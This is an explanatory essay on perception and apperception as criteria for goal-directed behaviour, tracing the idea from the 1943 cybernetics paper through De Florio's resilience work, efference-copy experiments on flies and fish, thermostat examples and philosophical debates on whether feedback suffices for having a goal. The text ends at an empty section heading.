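# Perception and apperception as criteria for goal-directed behaviour

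## The two criteria and where they come from

In *Quality Indicators for Collective Systems Resilience* (2014), Vincenzo De Florio used the terms perception and apperception for two capacities that a system needs to steer itself towards a goal. A system has perception if it perceives the relation between its own actions and its goal, and apperception if it adjusts its behaviour to reach the goal. De Florio, then a computer scientist at the University of Antwerp, built on a short 1943 paper that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Few other writers use this pair of terms, but the same criteria appear under other names in control theory, animal psychology, the philosophy of action and research on AI agents.

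The criteria are meant to separate pursuing an end state from merely arriving at it. A marble dropped into a bowl rolls back and forth until it comes to rest at the bottom. It does this from any starting point, and if someone pushes it up the side, it rolls down again. Still, hardly anyone would say that the marble is trying to get to the bottom, and a small dent halfway down will hold it there for good. A cat chasing a mouse also reaches an end state if it catches the mouse, but it turns when the mouse turns and goes round a chair that is in the way. The criteria should identify what the cat has that the marble lacks, and help us decide whether a thermostat, a bacterium or a computer program has it too.

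A thermostat set to 20 degrees illustrates the basic terms. The *goal* is the condition the behaviour aims for, here a room at 20 degrees. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to turn observations into actions, such as "heater on below 19.5 degrees, off above 20.5". *Feedback* occurs when the results of an action return to the system as input and affect what it does next. Feedback is *negative* if the distance from the goal drives action that reduces that distance. A *model* is an internal structure that can be used to predict what an action will do. The simple on-off rule contains no obvious model, but a thermostat with a stored estimate of how fast the room loses heat could switch the heater on before the temperature dropped.

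### The classification of 1943

The physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow wanted one scheme that would cover both animals and machines. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), they therefore described objects from the outside and deliberately left out their inner structure. An object's output is any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input is any outside event that modifies it. They defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, a definition so broad that it is not very informative until one divides behaviour into kinds.

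They first divided behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, and passive otherwise. A thrown object is passive because all its energy comes from the throw, and a soaring bird is passive because it only controls energy that stays outside it. This step excludes the marble, because gravity supplies its energy.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless. Behaviour is purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. Most of the paper's examples are machines. Designers build a roulette wheel specifically to be purposeless. A clock has a purpose for its maker, but its movement does not tend towards any final condition. A gun can be used for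 a purpose, but hitting a target is not intrinsic to how it works, because it can also be fired at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, is purposeful in itself.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague and leaves the definition largely meaningless in operational terms. They kept the concept anyway, arguing that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. A person who decides to drink from a glass selects the act of drinking, and the muscle contractions follow without any separate command. This is a reasonable point about people, but it applies to the torpedo only by analogy, so the scheme depends on an observer's interpretation to identify goals.

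De Florio's criteria depend on the next division, between purposeful behaviour with feedback and purposeful behaviour without it. Engineers also use "feedback" for an amplifier that returns some of its output energy as input, but this is positive feedback and corrects nothing. In the paper, feedback means negative feedback, in which the margin of error between the object and its goal controls what the object does. One example of purposeful behaviour without feedback is a machine aimed at a luminous object although the machine is insensitive to light. Another is a snake striking at a frog, or a frog at a fly. The strike is so fast that nerve impulses from the eye would probably not reach the muscles in time to change it.

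"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" appears to contradict its own class of non-feedback purposeful behaviour when it states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The paper's explanation is that some signal from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. The snake has to locate the frog before it strikes, but its strike belongs to the non-feedback class because no signal modifies the movement once it has begun.

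Feedback does not guarantee success. Suppose that a machine stands at a distance e from its goal and at each step moves by k times that distance. The distance left over is

e′ = e − ke = (1 − k)e.

With k between 0 and 1, the error shrinks steadily. With k between 1 and 2, the machine overshoots each time, but by less and less. With k above 2, it swings ever more widely about the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this last kind of failure, without the algebra, in a machine that chases a moving light. They noticed that it resembles a symptom of damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When a patient with this damage carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand oscillates more and more as the glass gets near, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The patient's hand adjusts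 all the time and still fails, which shows that adjusting one's behaviour is different from adjusting it so as to reach the goal.

Behaviour with feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls the cat's behaviour first-order prediction, because the cat has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a bow or a sling is of a higher order still. What an animal can predict depends partly on its senses. According to the paper, a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell gives it only spatial information. Prediction also depends on internal organisation, and the paper considers it likely, without offering an experiment, that a rat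 or a dog cannot manage predictions of the third or fourth order.

In this scheme, "teleological" means purposeful behaviour with feedback. The word had a bad reputation because many people took teleology to mean that a later event, the end, causes an earlier one. Rosenblueth and colleagues dropped that idea and used "teleological behaviour" to mean behaviour controlled by negative feedback. The controlling error is the difference between the object's present state and the final state that one interprets as its purpose. Since this difference exists in the present, the definition is compatible with determinism. Oddly, though, it counts a thermostat's switching as teleological but not a frog's strike at a fly. Philosophers soon disputed whether feedback is enough for having a goal.

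### De Florio's two capacities

De Florio came to this scheme from engineering. He studied resilience, the ability of a system to absorb or tolerate change without losing its characteristic traits or expected behaviour, and wanted to rank systems by how they respond to change. He adopts the 1943 definition of teleological behaviour and observes that it requires two capabilities. The first, which he calls perception, is "being able to perceive the relationship between one's actions and one's goal". The second, apperception, is being able to adjust one's behaviour dynamically to maximise the chances of reaching the goal. He credits both names to his own workshop paper from the year before, *Preliminary Contributions Towards Auto-Resilience* (2013).

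The passage is only a couple of sentences long, but it changes the kind of claim at issue. The 1943 paper sorts behaviour by what an observer can see from outside. De Florio says what a system must be able to do for its behaviour to belong in one of the paper's classes, and he presents this as an observation, without an argument. Both of his conditions also seem to require more than negative feedback does. A signal from the goal can tell a system how far off it is without telling it what its own actions contributed, and a rule that reduces the error need not maximise the chance of any outcome.

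Other behaviours need further capacities, which he numbers from three to six:

- For simple prediction, a system must be able to shape its action by an extrapolated future state, along one or a few dimensions. His example is a compiler, a program that translates source code for a computer, which guesses the outcome of a branch in the code so that more instructions can run in an overlapping sequence.
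- For social prediction, it must also take account of the present and likely future states of its neighbours. Traders do this when they try to guess what other traders will choose. So do colonies of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, which under stress choose between cooperative and selfish strategies according to an estimate of what their fellows are doing.
- For what he calls complex multivariate behaviour, it must carry out several extrapolations along different dimensions, as a manager does who plans from many separate indications.
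- The last capacity is that of helping to build a shared social environment, for instance through a temporary alliance between competing firms.

The capacities for prediction extend the last division of the 1943 scheme. The sixth comes from the study of organisations and has little to do with feedback.

In the same paper, De Florio says that a thermostat adjusts its behaviour teleologically as it tracks the temperature. By his account, then, a thermostat has both perception and apperception. He must mean something quite modest by perceiving the relation between one's actions and one's goal, although the phrase can be read more strongly, even as requiring a system to represent itself as the one pursuing the goal.

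### What apperception meant before

In philosophy, "apperception" has a different meaning. Leibniz formed the word from the French *s'apercevoir*, to notice. In section 14 of his *Monadology* of 1714, perception is a passing state that represents a multiplicity within a unity, and apperception is self-conscious awareness. He held that much perception occurs without apperception. For example, someone who hears the roar of the sea perceives every wave without noticing any one of them. He also thought that people who overlook the distinction mistake a long unconsciousness for death. Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, used "apperception" for self-consciousness. He distinguished the ordinary awareness of one's changing inner states from the "I think", which he considered more basic. The "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's representations, he argued, because otherwise they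 would not belong to a single subject and could not add up to experience of a world.

Neither meaning involves adjusting one's behaviour, since a thermostat does that without self-consciousness and a person lying awake in bed may be fully self-conscious without doing it. De Florio's "perception" is also narrower than Leibniz's, because it requires a grasp of how actions bear on a goal, whereas for Leibniz every simple substance perceives. *Leibniz's Monadology as Foundation for the Artificial Age Score* (2025) also borrows the pair for computing but stays closer to Leibniz. It turns his text into formulas for evaluating machine memory, in which perception is present whenever the total contribution of the input channels is above zero, and apperception rises as one channel stands out from the rest.

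### How De Florio's usage shifts

De Florio, too, uses "apperception" with different meanings in different papers. He credits the names to the workshop paper, but both words already appear in the title of his *On the Role of Perception and Apperception in Ubiquitous and Pervasive Environments* (2012), published a year earlier.

*On the Constituent Attributes of Software and Organisational Resilience* (published in 2013 and cited here as De Florio 2018, the date of its later online version) separates three abilities: perceiving changes in the environment, understanding what they imply, and planning and enacting adjustments. De Florio calls the second ability "awareness", and elsewhere also "apperception", and he places adjustment under planning. The article borrows the labels "thermostats" and "cells" from the economist Kenneth Boulding, who ranked systems by complexity in 1956. It classes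 thermostats as purposeful systems *without* feedback, which is odd because a thermostat switches a heater on and off according to the temperature it reads. The January 2014 account described above instead classes thermostats as teleological.

Two more papers of 2014 again change where the line falls between merely purposeful behaviour and behaviour with feedback. In *On the Behavioral Interpretation of System-Environment Fit and Auto-Resilience*, De Florio (2014) gives servomechanisms as an example of the first and plants growing towards the light as an example of the second. Rosenblueth and colleagues had used "servomechanism" for machines like the target-seeking torpedo, and they wrote that some servomechanisms are predictive, which in their scheme presupposes feedback. In *Behavior, Organization, Substance*, De Florio (2014) writes that basic teleological goals begin with cells and plants.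 He groups sorting algorithms with servomechanisms because they build no model of themselves or their environment. He also describes "advanced apperception", the ability to construct theories about present and past situations, and links it to prediction. In January, plain apperception was already a requirement for any teleological system, though someone who read only this paper might think that apperception separates the cat from the amoeba.

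His April 2014 blog post *Preconditions to Resilience* equates apperception with awareness, and says that awareness determines how a system uses the data of perception to model the "self" and the "world". The mention of a self brings his use of the word somewhat closer to Kant's. *On Resilient Behaviors in Computational Systems and Environments* (De Florio, 2015) lists perception and apperception among five "resilience organs". Apperception is now the ability to ascertain the consequences of change, and separate organs plan a response and carry it out.

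Much of the shifting probably arises because De Florio was trying to match a standard computing design, in which a program monitors its surroundings, analyses the data, plans, executes the plan and stores what it has learned. That design separates analysis from action, so apperception has to belong to one or the other, and he usually assigns it to analysis. The January 2014 wording is the exception, because it includes the adjustment itself in apperception. It also best fits the 1943 definition he started from, since it counts the thermostat, like the torpedo, as a system that feedback steers towards a goal.

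## Four meanings of perceiving how an action bears on a goal

De Florio's phrase about perceiving the relation between one's actions and one's goal has at least four readings, and some demand far more of a system than others:

- *Error sensing*: the system registers how far it is from the goal.
- *Effect sensing*: the system registers whether its own action brought the goal nearer.
- *Action-outcome knowledge*: the system represents which action leads to which outcome, and can use this when either changes.
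- *Self-attribution*: the system represents itself as the one pursuing the goal.

A system can meet each of these conditions without meeting the next. The example of a single room shows most of the differences. The room is at 15 degrees and the target is 20, so the error is 5 degrees. A controller reads the temperature at regular intervals and runs a unit that can heat or cool. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume for now that nothing else warms or cools the room.

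### Error sensing

To register an error, a system needs a part whose state varies with the distance from the goal, and through which that distance affects what the system does. In a thermostat this part is the thermometer. Holding a candle under it makes it read too high, and the heater then stays off in a cold room. The marble in the bowl has no such part that could give a wrong reading. Its equations can still look much like a thermostat's, because the force that pulls it back grows with its distance from the bottom.

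Suppose that the controller warms the room at each step by half the error. The error then runs 5, 2.5, 1.25 and soon becomes too small to matter. Now suppose that an electrician wires the unit backwards, so that it cools whenever the controller calls for heat. Each step now adds half the error instead of removing it:

e′ = e + 0.5e = 1.5e.

The error grows from 5 to 7.5 to 11.25 degrees as the temperature falls from 15 to 12.5 to 8.75. The thermometer is right at every step, and the controller responds more strongly as the room gets colder. The controller senses the error but not how its own output changes it.

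The correctly wired controller does not sense that heating reduces the error either. It has the same thermometer and rule, and it succeeds only because the electrician connected it properly. Any understanding of this belongs to the people who built and installed it. An ordinary thermostat meets De Florio's criterion, so the criterion requires only error sensing.

### Effect sensing

An engineer could fix the backwards controller without touching the wires by adding a rule that reverses the output if the error has grown since the last step. The first step still goes wrong, raising the error from 5 to 7.5. The rule then reverses the output, the unit warms the room by half of 7.5, and the error drops to 3.75 and then to 1.875. The rule needs only a memory for the previous error, a comparison and a switch, but with it the controller no longer depends on the electrician to wire it correctly. If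 someone crossed the wires again, it would recover after one bad step.

However, the rule detects only whether the error fell after the controller acted, and something other than the action may have caused the change. Suppose a unit with this rule is correctly wired, and someone opens a window for one step, which cools the room by 4 degrees. The unit removes 2.5 degrees of error and the window adds 4, so the error goes from 5 to 6.5. Because the error has grown, the rule reverses a heater that was working properly, and with the window shut again the error climbs to 9.75 before the rule switches back. The plain thermostat would have reduced the error to 3.25 in the same step. Conversely, if the wires are crossed but sunshine warms the room by 3 degrees, the error falls from 5 to 4.5, and the rule leaves the bad wiring alone.

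Effect sensing has a loose and a strict version. In the loose version, an agent only needs to register that things improved after it acted. In the strict version, it must separate the changes it caused from those it did not.

### How nervous systems separate their own effects from other changes

Animals face the same problem. When a person's eyes move, the image of the room sweeps across the retina much as it would if the room moved, but the room appears to stay still. Physiologists call sensory input caused by an animal's own movement *reafference*, and input caused by outside events *exafference*. Fukutomi and Carlson (2020), in *A History of Corollary Discharge*, explain that sensory receptors cannot distinguish the two, so the central nervous system has to. It could do this with an *efference copy*, an internal copy of the motor command. If the nervous system can work out from the command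 what input the movement should produce, it can subtract this from the actual input, and what remains must come from outside. This is called the reafference principle.

The same subtraction would help in the room with the open window. The controller's command should have reduced the error by 2.5 degrees, but the error rose by 1.5. The difference of 4 degrees is what the window contributed. But the method fails if the expectation is wrong. With the window shut and the wires crossed, the command is again expected to reduce the error by 2.5 degrees, but it raises the error by 2.5. The subtraction leaves 5 degrees that seem to come from outside, although nothing outside has changed.

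Two research groups independently put animals in much this position in 1950. In Germany, von Holst and Mittelstaedt discussed a puzzle about the fly *Eristalis* in *Das Reafferenzprinzip* (1950). When the fly walked inside a rotating cylinder with vertical stripes, it turned with the cylinder. This reflex, called the optomotor response, keeps the visual scene steady. When the cylinder stood still, the fly turned on its own without difficulty. But a fly that turns left sees the stripes move right, so the reflex should turn it straight back.

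Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested whether the reflex switches off during a voluntary turn by rotating the fly's head 180 degrees about the long axis of the body, which swapped leftward and rightward motion in its view. Once the fly began to move in either direction, it circled continuously. If the reflex were off during voluntary turns, the rotation should have made no difference to them. According to *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, wax held the head in place, and the fly moved fairly normally in darkness, which makes it unlikely that the operation had just damaged its ability to walk.

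Von Holst and Mittelstaedt inferred that the reflex stays on and that an efference copy normally cancels the visual motion the fly's own turn produces. When a normal fly turns left, the copy cancels the expected rightward motion, so the reflex is not triggered. When the fly with the rotated head turns left, the stripes appear to move left. The copy is still set for rightward motion, so it adds to the signal instead of cancelling it. The reflex then turns the fly further left, which produces more leftward motion.

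In the United States, the neuropsychologist Roger Sperry rotated one eye of a swellfish by 180 degrees and covered the other with a foil blinder. The fish circled as the fly had done. Sperry then removed various organs and brain regions to find the source of the circling. Fukutomi and Carlson report that it stopped only when he removed the part of the optic tectum, a visual region of the midbrain, that received input from the rotated eye. Removing the balance organs, the forebrain or the cerebellum had no effect. He concluded that the tectum combines signals from the eye with a *corollary discharge*, his term for a signal that accompanies the motor command. The result rules out a conflict with the sense of balance as the cause, but it is weaker evidence for the discharge, because removing the region that receives the eye's signals would also stop circling driven by vision alone.

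#### Whether the circling requires a copy

Mittelstaedt soon had doubts of his own. As Heisenberg and Wolf (1979), in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation*, recount, he pointed out in 1951 that one could explain the fly's behaviour without any efference copy, by adding a turning impulse from within the fly to an ordinary visual control loop. A little algebra shows how this could work. Let c be the speed at which the fly would turn without the reflex, w the speed at which it does turn, and g the strength of the reflex. In a normal fly the reflex opposes the turn:

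w = c − gw, so w = c / (1 + g).

The fly still turns, but more slowly. Rotating the head reverses the sign of the reflex, so that w = c + gw. If g is 1 or more, there is no steady speed in the direction of the turn, and the fly speeds up until its legs can go no faster. This is the same behaviour as the backwards thermostat, and the equations contain no copy of a command.

On this explanation, a fly that follows the rotating cylinder closely must have a strong reflex. To turn at nine-tenths of the cylinder's speed, for example, it would need a g of 9. Its own turns would then reach only a tenth of c, so it would have to send a command ten times as strong as the turn it was going to make. This is possible, but the fly turns easily in a stationary cylinder, which counts somewhat against the explanation.

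Powers (2010), in *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory*, rejects von Holst's diagram for a different reason. In the diagram, the command goes to the muscles, and the difference between the copy and the returning signal goes up to higher centres. Powers sends the difference to the muscles instead, which turns the diagram into a standard negative-feedback loop. The command then specifies a target instead of a movement, and the difference is the error. He argues that this explains why, as von Holst had also noticed, a fish that is holding itself vertically or lying on its side returns by reflex to that posture when disturbed, not to its normal one. This is expected if commands set the reflex's target. On this account, the fish needs only error sensing to hold its posture.

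Later experiments on the fruit fly *Drosophila* give better evidence for a copy. Heisenberg and Wolf glued flies to an instrument that measured how hard they tried to turn, and a motor moved the surrounding scene accordingly. Occasionally a fly produced a burst of turning force that lasted about half a second. During the burst, the fly did not respond when the scene moved as the fly's own turn would make it move, but it made a fast, vigorous turn when the scene moved the other way. The fly would have ignored both movements if it were blind during its turns, and should have responded to both if it had no copy. The result calls for some caution because the fixed fly lacked most of the usual feedback, which made its bursts three to four times as long as those of a fly that is free to turn.

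Recordings from neurons also suggest that flies have an efference copy, although the circling of 1950 did not prove it. Kim, Fitzgerald and Maimon (2015), in *Cellular evidence for efference copy in Drosophila visuomotor processing*, supplied the missing direct electrical evidence, from visual neurons in flies. Kim, Fenk and colleagues (2016), in *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system*, extended this work to nine cells that help to drive the optomotor response. *Quantitative Predictions Orchestrate Visual Signaling in Drosophila* reports that signals linked to the motor command silence the cells' expected response to rotation about the axis of the turn but leave them sensitive to rotation about other axes.

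#### What a copy leaves out

Sensory processing can change during movement without a copy of the motor command, because the moving body also sends signals back. Fukutomi and Carlson describe two ways to tell these causes apart. If experimenters move an animal's eye, there is no motor command, so any effect must come from sensory feedback. If they paralyse the muscles, there is a command but no movement, so any effect must come from a corollary discharge. Some visual neurons in crayfish stopped responding even when experimenters moved the eye, so sensory feedback alone was enough. In a restrained cricket, by contrast, a neuron that responds to air currents received inhibition whenever the nerve to a leg fired in bursts, although the leg was not moving.

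Even a perfect copy would provide only part of effect sensing, because it carries no information about the goal. A dogfish senses water movement with hair cells along its body. Nerve fibres from the brain inhibit these cells when the fish swims, but the fibres stay silent when someone else moves it. This inhibition protects the cells from overstimulation, regardless of whether the fish is getting closer to a goal, and it suppresses evidence about what the swimming does. Mormyrids, a family of weakly electric fish, both suppress and use the electric pulses they emit. Their communication pathway blocks out their own pulse as noise, but their pathway for finding objects relies on it because nearby objects distort the pulse.

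The circling fly and fish did not correct a fault that the reversing thermostat corrects after one bad step, but this hardly means that a thermostat understands its situation better than a fish does. An animal can sense the effects of its actions in one activity and not in another, so it makes more sense to ask whether it does so in a particular behaviour than to ask about the animal as a whole.

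### Action-outcome knowledge

The reversing thermostat has one output, which it can run in either direction. Suppose it also controls the blinds and the window. It has no way of choosing among them before it has tried them, and even afterwards it stores only whether the last step made things better or worse.

A third controller stores a list of what each action does in an hour: the heater raises the temperature by 4 degrees, opening the blinds raises it by 1, and opening the window lowers it by 3. When the room is 5 degrees below its target, the controller can calculate that the heater and the blinds together will bring it to the target, even if it has never used the two together. If someone then lowers the target by 3 degrees, the controller can open the window at once. If someone crosses the heater's wires, the controller needs to correct only one entry, and every plan that involves the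 heater changes accordingly.

The controller can use the knowledge "when either changes" because it stores what an action does separately from how desirable the result is, so it can revise one and keep the other. A simpler learning controller might just strengthen any action that was followed by a drop in the error. With enough practice it would use the heater as reliably as the controller with the list, but when the target dropped it would keep heating until further experience weakened the habit. Experiments on rats and chicks test for this difference by changing what an action leads to or how much the animal wants the result.

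"Knowledge" is a slightly generous word here, since entries in the list may be false. Some control theorists argue that any successful controller must contain a model of what it controls, and in that sense even the plain thermostat might have one. But the thermostat's rule of heating by half the error is useful for only one job. It can't be used to work out what the heater would do if the target were different, or whether the blinds would work instead.

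A later reading also does not always include the earlier ones. If the thermometer breaks, the third controller still has its list of what the heater, blinds and window do, but it can no longer measure how far the room is from 20 degrees.

### Self-attribution

The third controller combines a target with a set of effects, but nothing in its list refers to the controller itself. Suppose two such controllers, A and B, share a building, and each can read a log of what both have done. Controller A might predict from the log that A will go on heating until the room reaches 20 degrees, just as it predicts what B will do. For self-attribution, it must also represent that A is the system making the prediction and that the target is its own.

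*Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way for a program to acquire something like a perception of how its actions bear on a goal. At first the program only follows rules and has no notion of goals, its own abilities or its surroundings. It records its actions and the facts that hold before and after each one. From these records it learns what each action requires and changes, and which facts must come about before others. It also learns a set of facts that its behaviour tends to bring about, which it stores as its goal. It can then explain an earlier action by what it achieved, or by how it made a later action possible.

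Botelho and colleagues describe an imaginary robot that welds panels onto car doors and then fits the doors to the car. At first it only carries out instructions. After observing itself, it comes to describe itself as aiming at a car with welded and fitted doors. Picking up the welding torch now matters because the robot needs it to weld, and a broken welding station counts as bad because it prevents the robot from reaching its goal. Damage to the engine does not matter, since the engine plays no part in the goals the robot has discovered. Botelho and colleagues call such concerns "cold", meaning that the robot has the information that something matters to its goals, without necessarily feeling anything.

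They also separate seeing oneself as having a goal from adopting it. A program might use goals only to make sense of what it does while its original rules still produce all its behaviour, so attributing a goal to itself does not show that it is pursuing one. It adopts a goal if it then shapes its behaviour to reach that goal, and they built one agent that did this with a planning algorithm. For their purposes, it does not matter whether the system really has goals. They hold that a thermostat has no goals that determine its behaviour, even if an observer can usefully describe it as if it did.

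It is less clear that the program represents *itself*. The notation has a term for a set of goal facts but none for the agent that has the goal. A second program watching the welding robot could store the same facts. In the first program, they count as facts about the self only because its own sensors supplied them and its own planner can use them. This may be enough, since people seldom state that their thoughts are their own, but then self-attribution depends on how a system uses a representation, not on what the representation contains.

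Botelho and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet developed a test for whether a program has such concerns. Animal researchers commonly test for self-recognition by checking whether an animal touches a mark on its body that it can see only in a mirror, but a programmer could write a program to pass this test without any self-recognition. They mention a robot that learned, without instruction, to distinguish its own moving parts from those of others in a mirror. This is more impressive, but it concerns the robot's body, not its goals.

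De Florio ascribes self-awareness to animals and humans, but says computer-controlled physical devices do not have it yet. Even a thermostat has perception in his sense, so self-awareness cannot be part of what he means by the word.

### Five cases compared

Most verdicts in the table below follow directly from the definitions, but four are open to dispute. The reversing thermostat has effect sensing if the loose version is enough, but not if a system must be able to tell its own effects from those of an open window.

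A homing missile registers the direction of its target. If it registers nothing else and the wires to its fins are crossed, it will steer away from the target without detecting the fault, like the backwards thermostat. A missile that also measures its own turning could detect the fault, so whether a missile perceives how its steering bears on its goal depends on its design. A missile may also be one of the predictive servomechanisms that Rosenblueth and colleagues mentioned, and use equations for its own flight. One may call this action-outcome knowledge, or say that the engineers have the knowledge and the missile only carries out their calculations.

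The person reaching for a glass clearly meets the first three conditions. The patient with cerebellar damage probably does too, since he can see his hand swinging and knows what he is trying to do, even though he cannot steady it. Self-attribution is harder to judge. Rosenblueth and colleagues based the concept of purpose on our awareness of voluntary activity, and some philosophers think that acting intentionally requires knowing what one is doing. But people reach for a glass in the middle of a conversation without thinking about it.

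| Case | Error sensing | Effect sensing | Action-outcome knowledge | Self-attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reversing thermostat | Yes | Disputed: yes only in the loose version | No | No |
| Homing missile | Yes | Disputed: depends on whether it measures its own turning | Disputed: the knowledge may belong to its designers | No |
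| Person reaching for a glass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed: the reach may be absent-minded |

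## Whether feedback is enough for having a goal

A thermostat senses an error and adjusts the heater to reduce it. Philosophers soon disagreed about whether such a device has a goal or only behaves as if it had one. The case for saying that it has one rests on four premises:

1. Observers learn what people and animals are after by watching what they do.
2. If a pattern of behaviour justifies attributing a goal to an animal, the same pattern justifies attributing one to a machine.
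3. The pattern that justifies it is that the animal approaches an end state and corrects its course when something pushes it off.
4. A system that senses its error and adjusts to reduce it produces this pattern.

If all four are true, sensing and correcting error is enough for having a goal. In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues made a somewhat weaker claim. They treated signals from the goal as necessary but not sufficient, and called behaviour teleological only if an observer could already interpret it as purposeful. Critics still attacked the claim that feedback is sufficient, and Rosenblueth and Wiener came close to defending it in their reply.

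### The exchange of 1950

The philosopher Richard Taylor argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the 1943 definitions applied to almost any object. If behaviour is any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, then any static object among moving ones is behaving. A rock lying still in a stream behaves because the water moves past it. The 1943 paper also defines a goal by a "correlation" with another object or event but does not define the word. Taylor took it in the ordinary sense that two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. But everything that stops does so in some relation to something else. A clock whose spring runs down just as a train leaves the station has reached a final condition correlated with the departure.

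Requiring negative feedback excludes the clock, but negative feedback is not obviously enough for having a goal. Taylor suggested that an object is under negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. This description does not include a goal, and it also fits a boat whose speed settles at a steady value because drag increases as it speeds up. We would not say that the boat is aiming at that speed.

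Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year, complaining that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback devices, opens with an example from their reply, in which a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls were steering instead of a human driver. If the man dodges, the car turns after him in either case. They held that a purpose must be recognisable from the act, without speculation about what is inside the acting object. They also thought that a machine's purpose need not be its designer's. Tugby (2024) recounts in *The property of goal-directedness* that they pointed out that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people against its designer's intentions.

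The example supports the second premise better than the third. It describes the car as having the "clear purpose" of running the man down, so it assumes what the observer is supposed to discover. A driver who wanted only to frighten the man, or to return his wallet, might follow him along the same road and make the same turns. If the man escapes through a gate, the observer never learns which of these the driver wanted to do.

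In his rejoinder, Taylor accepted the complaint that he had not said what purpose is. On his account, a purposeful agent desires something, believes that its behaviour will help bring it about, and behaves accordingly. Neither the belief nor the desire has to be conscious. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also observed that agents can know what they are trying to do without watching their own behaviour. He doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

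Taylor's belief condition amounts to action-outcome knowledge, so on his view sensing error is not enough for having a goal. But tacit beliefs make the condition easier to meet. If the man believed something about a chair without ever having considered the matter, a defender of the thermostat may say that the thermostat tacitly believes that heating warms rooms. To resist this, Taylor would need to explain what a tacit belief is beyond a disposition to behave. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, noticed that both sides also accepted the concept of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds.

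### Goals that do not exist and goals that compete

In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two problems that remain even if everyone agrees on what feedback is. The first concerns goals that do not exist. Suppose a man feels his way round a dark kitchen looking for matches, but there are none in the house. His behaviour is clearly purposeful, yet no signals can reach him from matches that are not there. This case is worse for the 1943 account than that of a torpedo that misses a ship, because the torpedo has at least received signals from the ship.

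Defenders of feedback can reply that a thermostat is in a similar position. When a room is at 15 degrees and the thermostat is set to 20, no signal can come from a room at 20 degrees, because there isn't one yet. The thermostat compares the current temperature with a stored setting. The man, too, can compare each thing he touches with what he knows about matches. This reply works, but it places the goal in something the system stores, not in its surroundings. The man also gets much less information from feedback than the thermostat does. A thermometer shows how large the error is, but when the man touches a corkscrew, he learns only that he has not found a match yet, not where to reach next.

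Scheffler's second problem is that the same behaviour fits several goals. He raised it against the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who had explained goal-directed behaviour by the variety of conditions under which it reaches its end. Observers can establish that variety only from past successes, so the account leaves out systems that seldom or never succeed, such as a machine that always overshoots. If Braithwaite drops the demand for success, however, the behaviour no longer identifies the goal. For example, when a cat crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges, its behaviour does not determine whether it is trying to catch a mouse or a bird.

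An obvious answer is that the cat would have gone after a mouse if one had appeared. Scheffler objected that it would also have gone after a bowl of cream. By this test, the cat has two goals, although we supposed it was crouching there only for a mouse.

The same problem arises with the thermostat. Its feedback fits the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees and the goal of keeping the thermometer at 20 degrees equally well. When a candle under the thermometer makes the two temperatures differ, the thermostat's behaviour fits the second goal better. We would say that the candle has fooled the thermostat, but this is true only if the thermostat's goal concerns the room.

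Living systems also respond to signs of what matters rather than directly to the thing itself. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) describe how blood clots. Platelets, the cell fragments that form a clot, have no receptor for injuries. A damaged vessel exposes the protein collagen, and the platelets respond to a sequence of three amino acids that recurs in it. Hill and colleagues call such a sign a *marker*, and they argue that markers start and stop goal-directed actions. Clots sometimes form where they should not and block an artery. If the goal were only to respond to the marker, such a clot could count as a success. Hill and colleagues therefore judge an action by whether it is effective in the environment. This seems right for clotting, but it means that the signal in the feedback loop does not determine what the goal is.

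#### Repairing the account with "would have"

Tugby examines whether a more careful statement of what a system *would* do could solve these problems. In one version, the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would persistently pursue and catch a mouse that appeared. But if its owner would offer it salmon at just that moment, the cat would forget the mouse, even though it had been hunting one until then. Similarly, someone may have the goal of unlocking a door but give up on seeing an intimidating lock.

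One could also require the cat to keep the relevant psychological states for long enough. This deals with the salmon, but not with a bird of prey that tries to kill and only ever wounds. Whatever the circumstances, it behaves as if wounding were the goal. In *Teleology* (1976), Andrew Woodfield considered another clause on Braithwaite's behalf, that the behaviour would have reached its end if there had been no obstacle. Tugby replies that nobody could list every possible obstacle. If an obstacle is instead defined as whatever prevents the outcome, the clause means only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it, which is true of any outcome.

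Tugby suggests that goal-directedness is a real property of some systems, which explains what they would do in different circumstances but is distinct from it. On this view, a system can have a goal and always fail to achieve it. The view gives us no new way to find out what the goal is, but what a system would have done in other circumstances is still useful evidence, even if it does not define the goal. For example, if a cat leaves a hole when the smell of mice fades, but stays when someone removes a bowl of cream from the room, it was probably waiting for a mouse.

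### Nagel's conditions

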